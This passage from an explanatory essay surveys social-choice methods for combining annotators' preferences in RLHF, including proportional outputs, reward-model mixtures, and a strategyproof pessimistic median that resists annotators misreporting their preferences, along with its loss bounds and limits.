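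They also report that the method worked on recommendation tasks and language models, and could scale to both. An adjustable setting moves it from proportional answers towards the Condorcet winner. That setting may be necessary, because proportional answers depend only on people's first choices. If 1 percent of people most like an answer that the other 99 percent think is dangerous, a strictly proportional model gives it to one user in a hundred.

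Developers can also represent the disagreement in the model. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to fit a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. For the cycle, three reward models with weights of 40, 35 and 25 percent would match the shares in every contest, which no single set of scores can do. The developer could then show users several answers or let them pick the reward model closest to their own views.

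### The median labeller

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry more about annotators who lie. In one of their examples, two annotators judge responses by two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each, and B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If the developer adds up their honest rewards, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their rewards for warmth cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which raises the first annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

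Any method that completely prevents strategic misreporting has a large loss in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible mean utility in that case, or 1 percent with 100 annotators.

Their alternative is a median. It requires each annotator to make many comparisons, and the developer proceeds as follows:

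1. Estimate how much weight each annotator gives to every feature.
2. Work out the range of weights that fit each annotator's answers reasonably well.
3. Find every median that these ranges allow, taking the median separately for each feature.
4. Choose the policy whose score is highest when judged by whichever of those medians is least favourable to it.

The last step gives the method its name, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits someone's answers). Exaggerating doesn't move a median, but errors in the estimates can let an annotator gain a little by lying. Her gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. Those comparisons must also cover the whole range of possible policies, because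 a lie could lead to any of them.

All of this depends on the strong assumption that the model can combine any available level of one feature with any available level of the others. The assumption fails in the example with two responses, where the only way to get more detail is to give up all the warmth. Real responses often involve similar trade-offs. For example, a detailed answer can't also be very short. When the assumption holds, the best policy for a given set of weights maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Apart from the pessimism, the method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

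This raises the old question of whether a median is a good substitute for a mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if everyone is honest, the loss in mean utility is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from errors in the estimates. It grows with the number of annotators, so if the developer hires twice as many, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same.

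The first part can shrink only if the median weight is close to the mean weight in a large group, as it is when weights are spread symmetrically. Suppose instead that 60 percent of annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −4. The median is 1 and the mean is −1, however many annotators there are, so the method makes the model as warm as possible when making it as cold as possible would maximize mean utility. The guarantees are also proved only for linear rewards, so they don't establish how the method would perform on a real language model.

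### Asking people more

Estimating each annotator's weights separately takes a lot of data, but even a little extra information from each person can help. Suppose a developer asked everyone in the two populations at the start of this section to compare A and B twice, and remembering the first answer didn't affect the second. In the population where everyone is nearly indifferent, people would repeat their choice about 50 percent of the time. In the other, they would repeat it 62 percent of the time, because the minority almost always picks B. The win rate is 52 percent in both populations, but the developer could tell them apart by how often people repeat their choice.

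In practice people would remember, so it makes more sense to ask each person two different questions. Halpern and colleagues summarise recent work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues on rewards that depend linearly on features. With one comparison per person, nobody can tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With two, under mild conditions, the answers show how many people have each set of preferences. A developer could then maximise mean utility, the product of utilities or any other measure of welfare. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues similarly find that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals almost everything about their preferences.

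The extra answers help only if the rule uses information about who gave them. Borda and maximal lotteries pool all the comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that their distortion can't fall below the earlier limit however many comparisons each person makes. The same is true of any rule that never favours a response that loses to all the others. If the minority in the first distortion example shrinks from 17 to 16.5 percent, A loses to every other response, but its mean utility is still about twice as high as any other's. A rule that reliably maximises mean utility must therefore sometimes choose a response that loses every majority contest.

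These results show what developers could learn from unlimited data if the models of choice were correct, not how many annotators they would need. Annotators usually label many comparisons, so some developers may already have suitable data if they recorded who gave each answer. Halpern and colleagues also mention response time as a source of information that is very easy to collect. A quick answer may indicate a strong preference, though it may also come from someone who reads fast or isn't paying attention.
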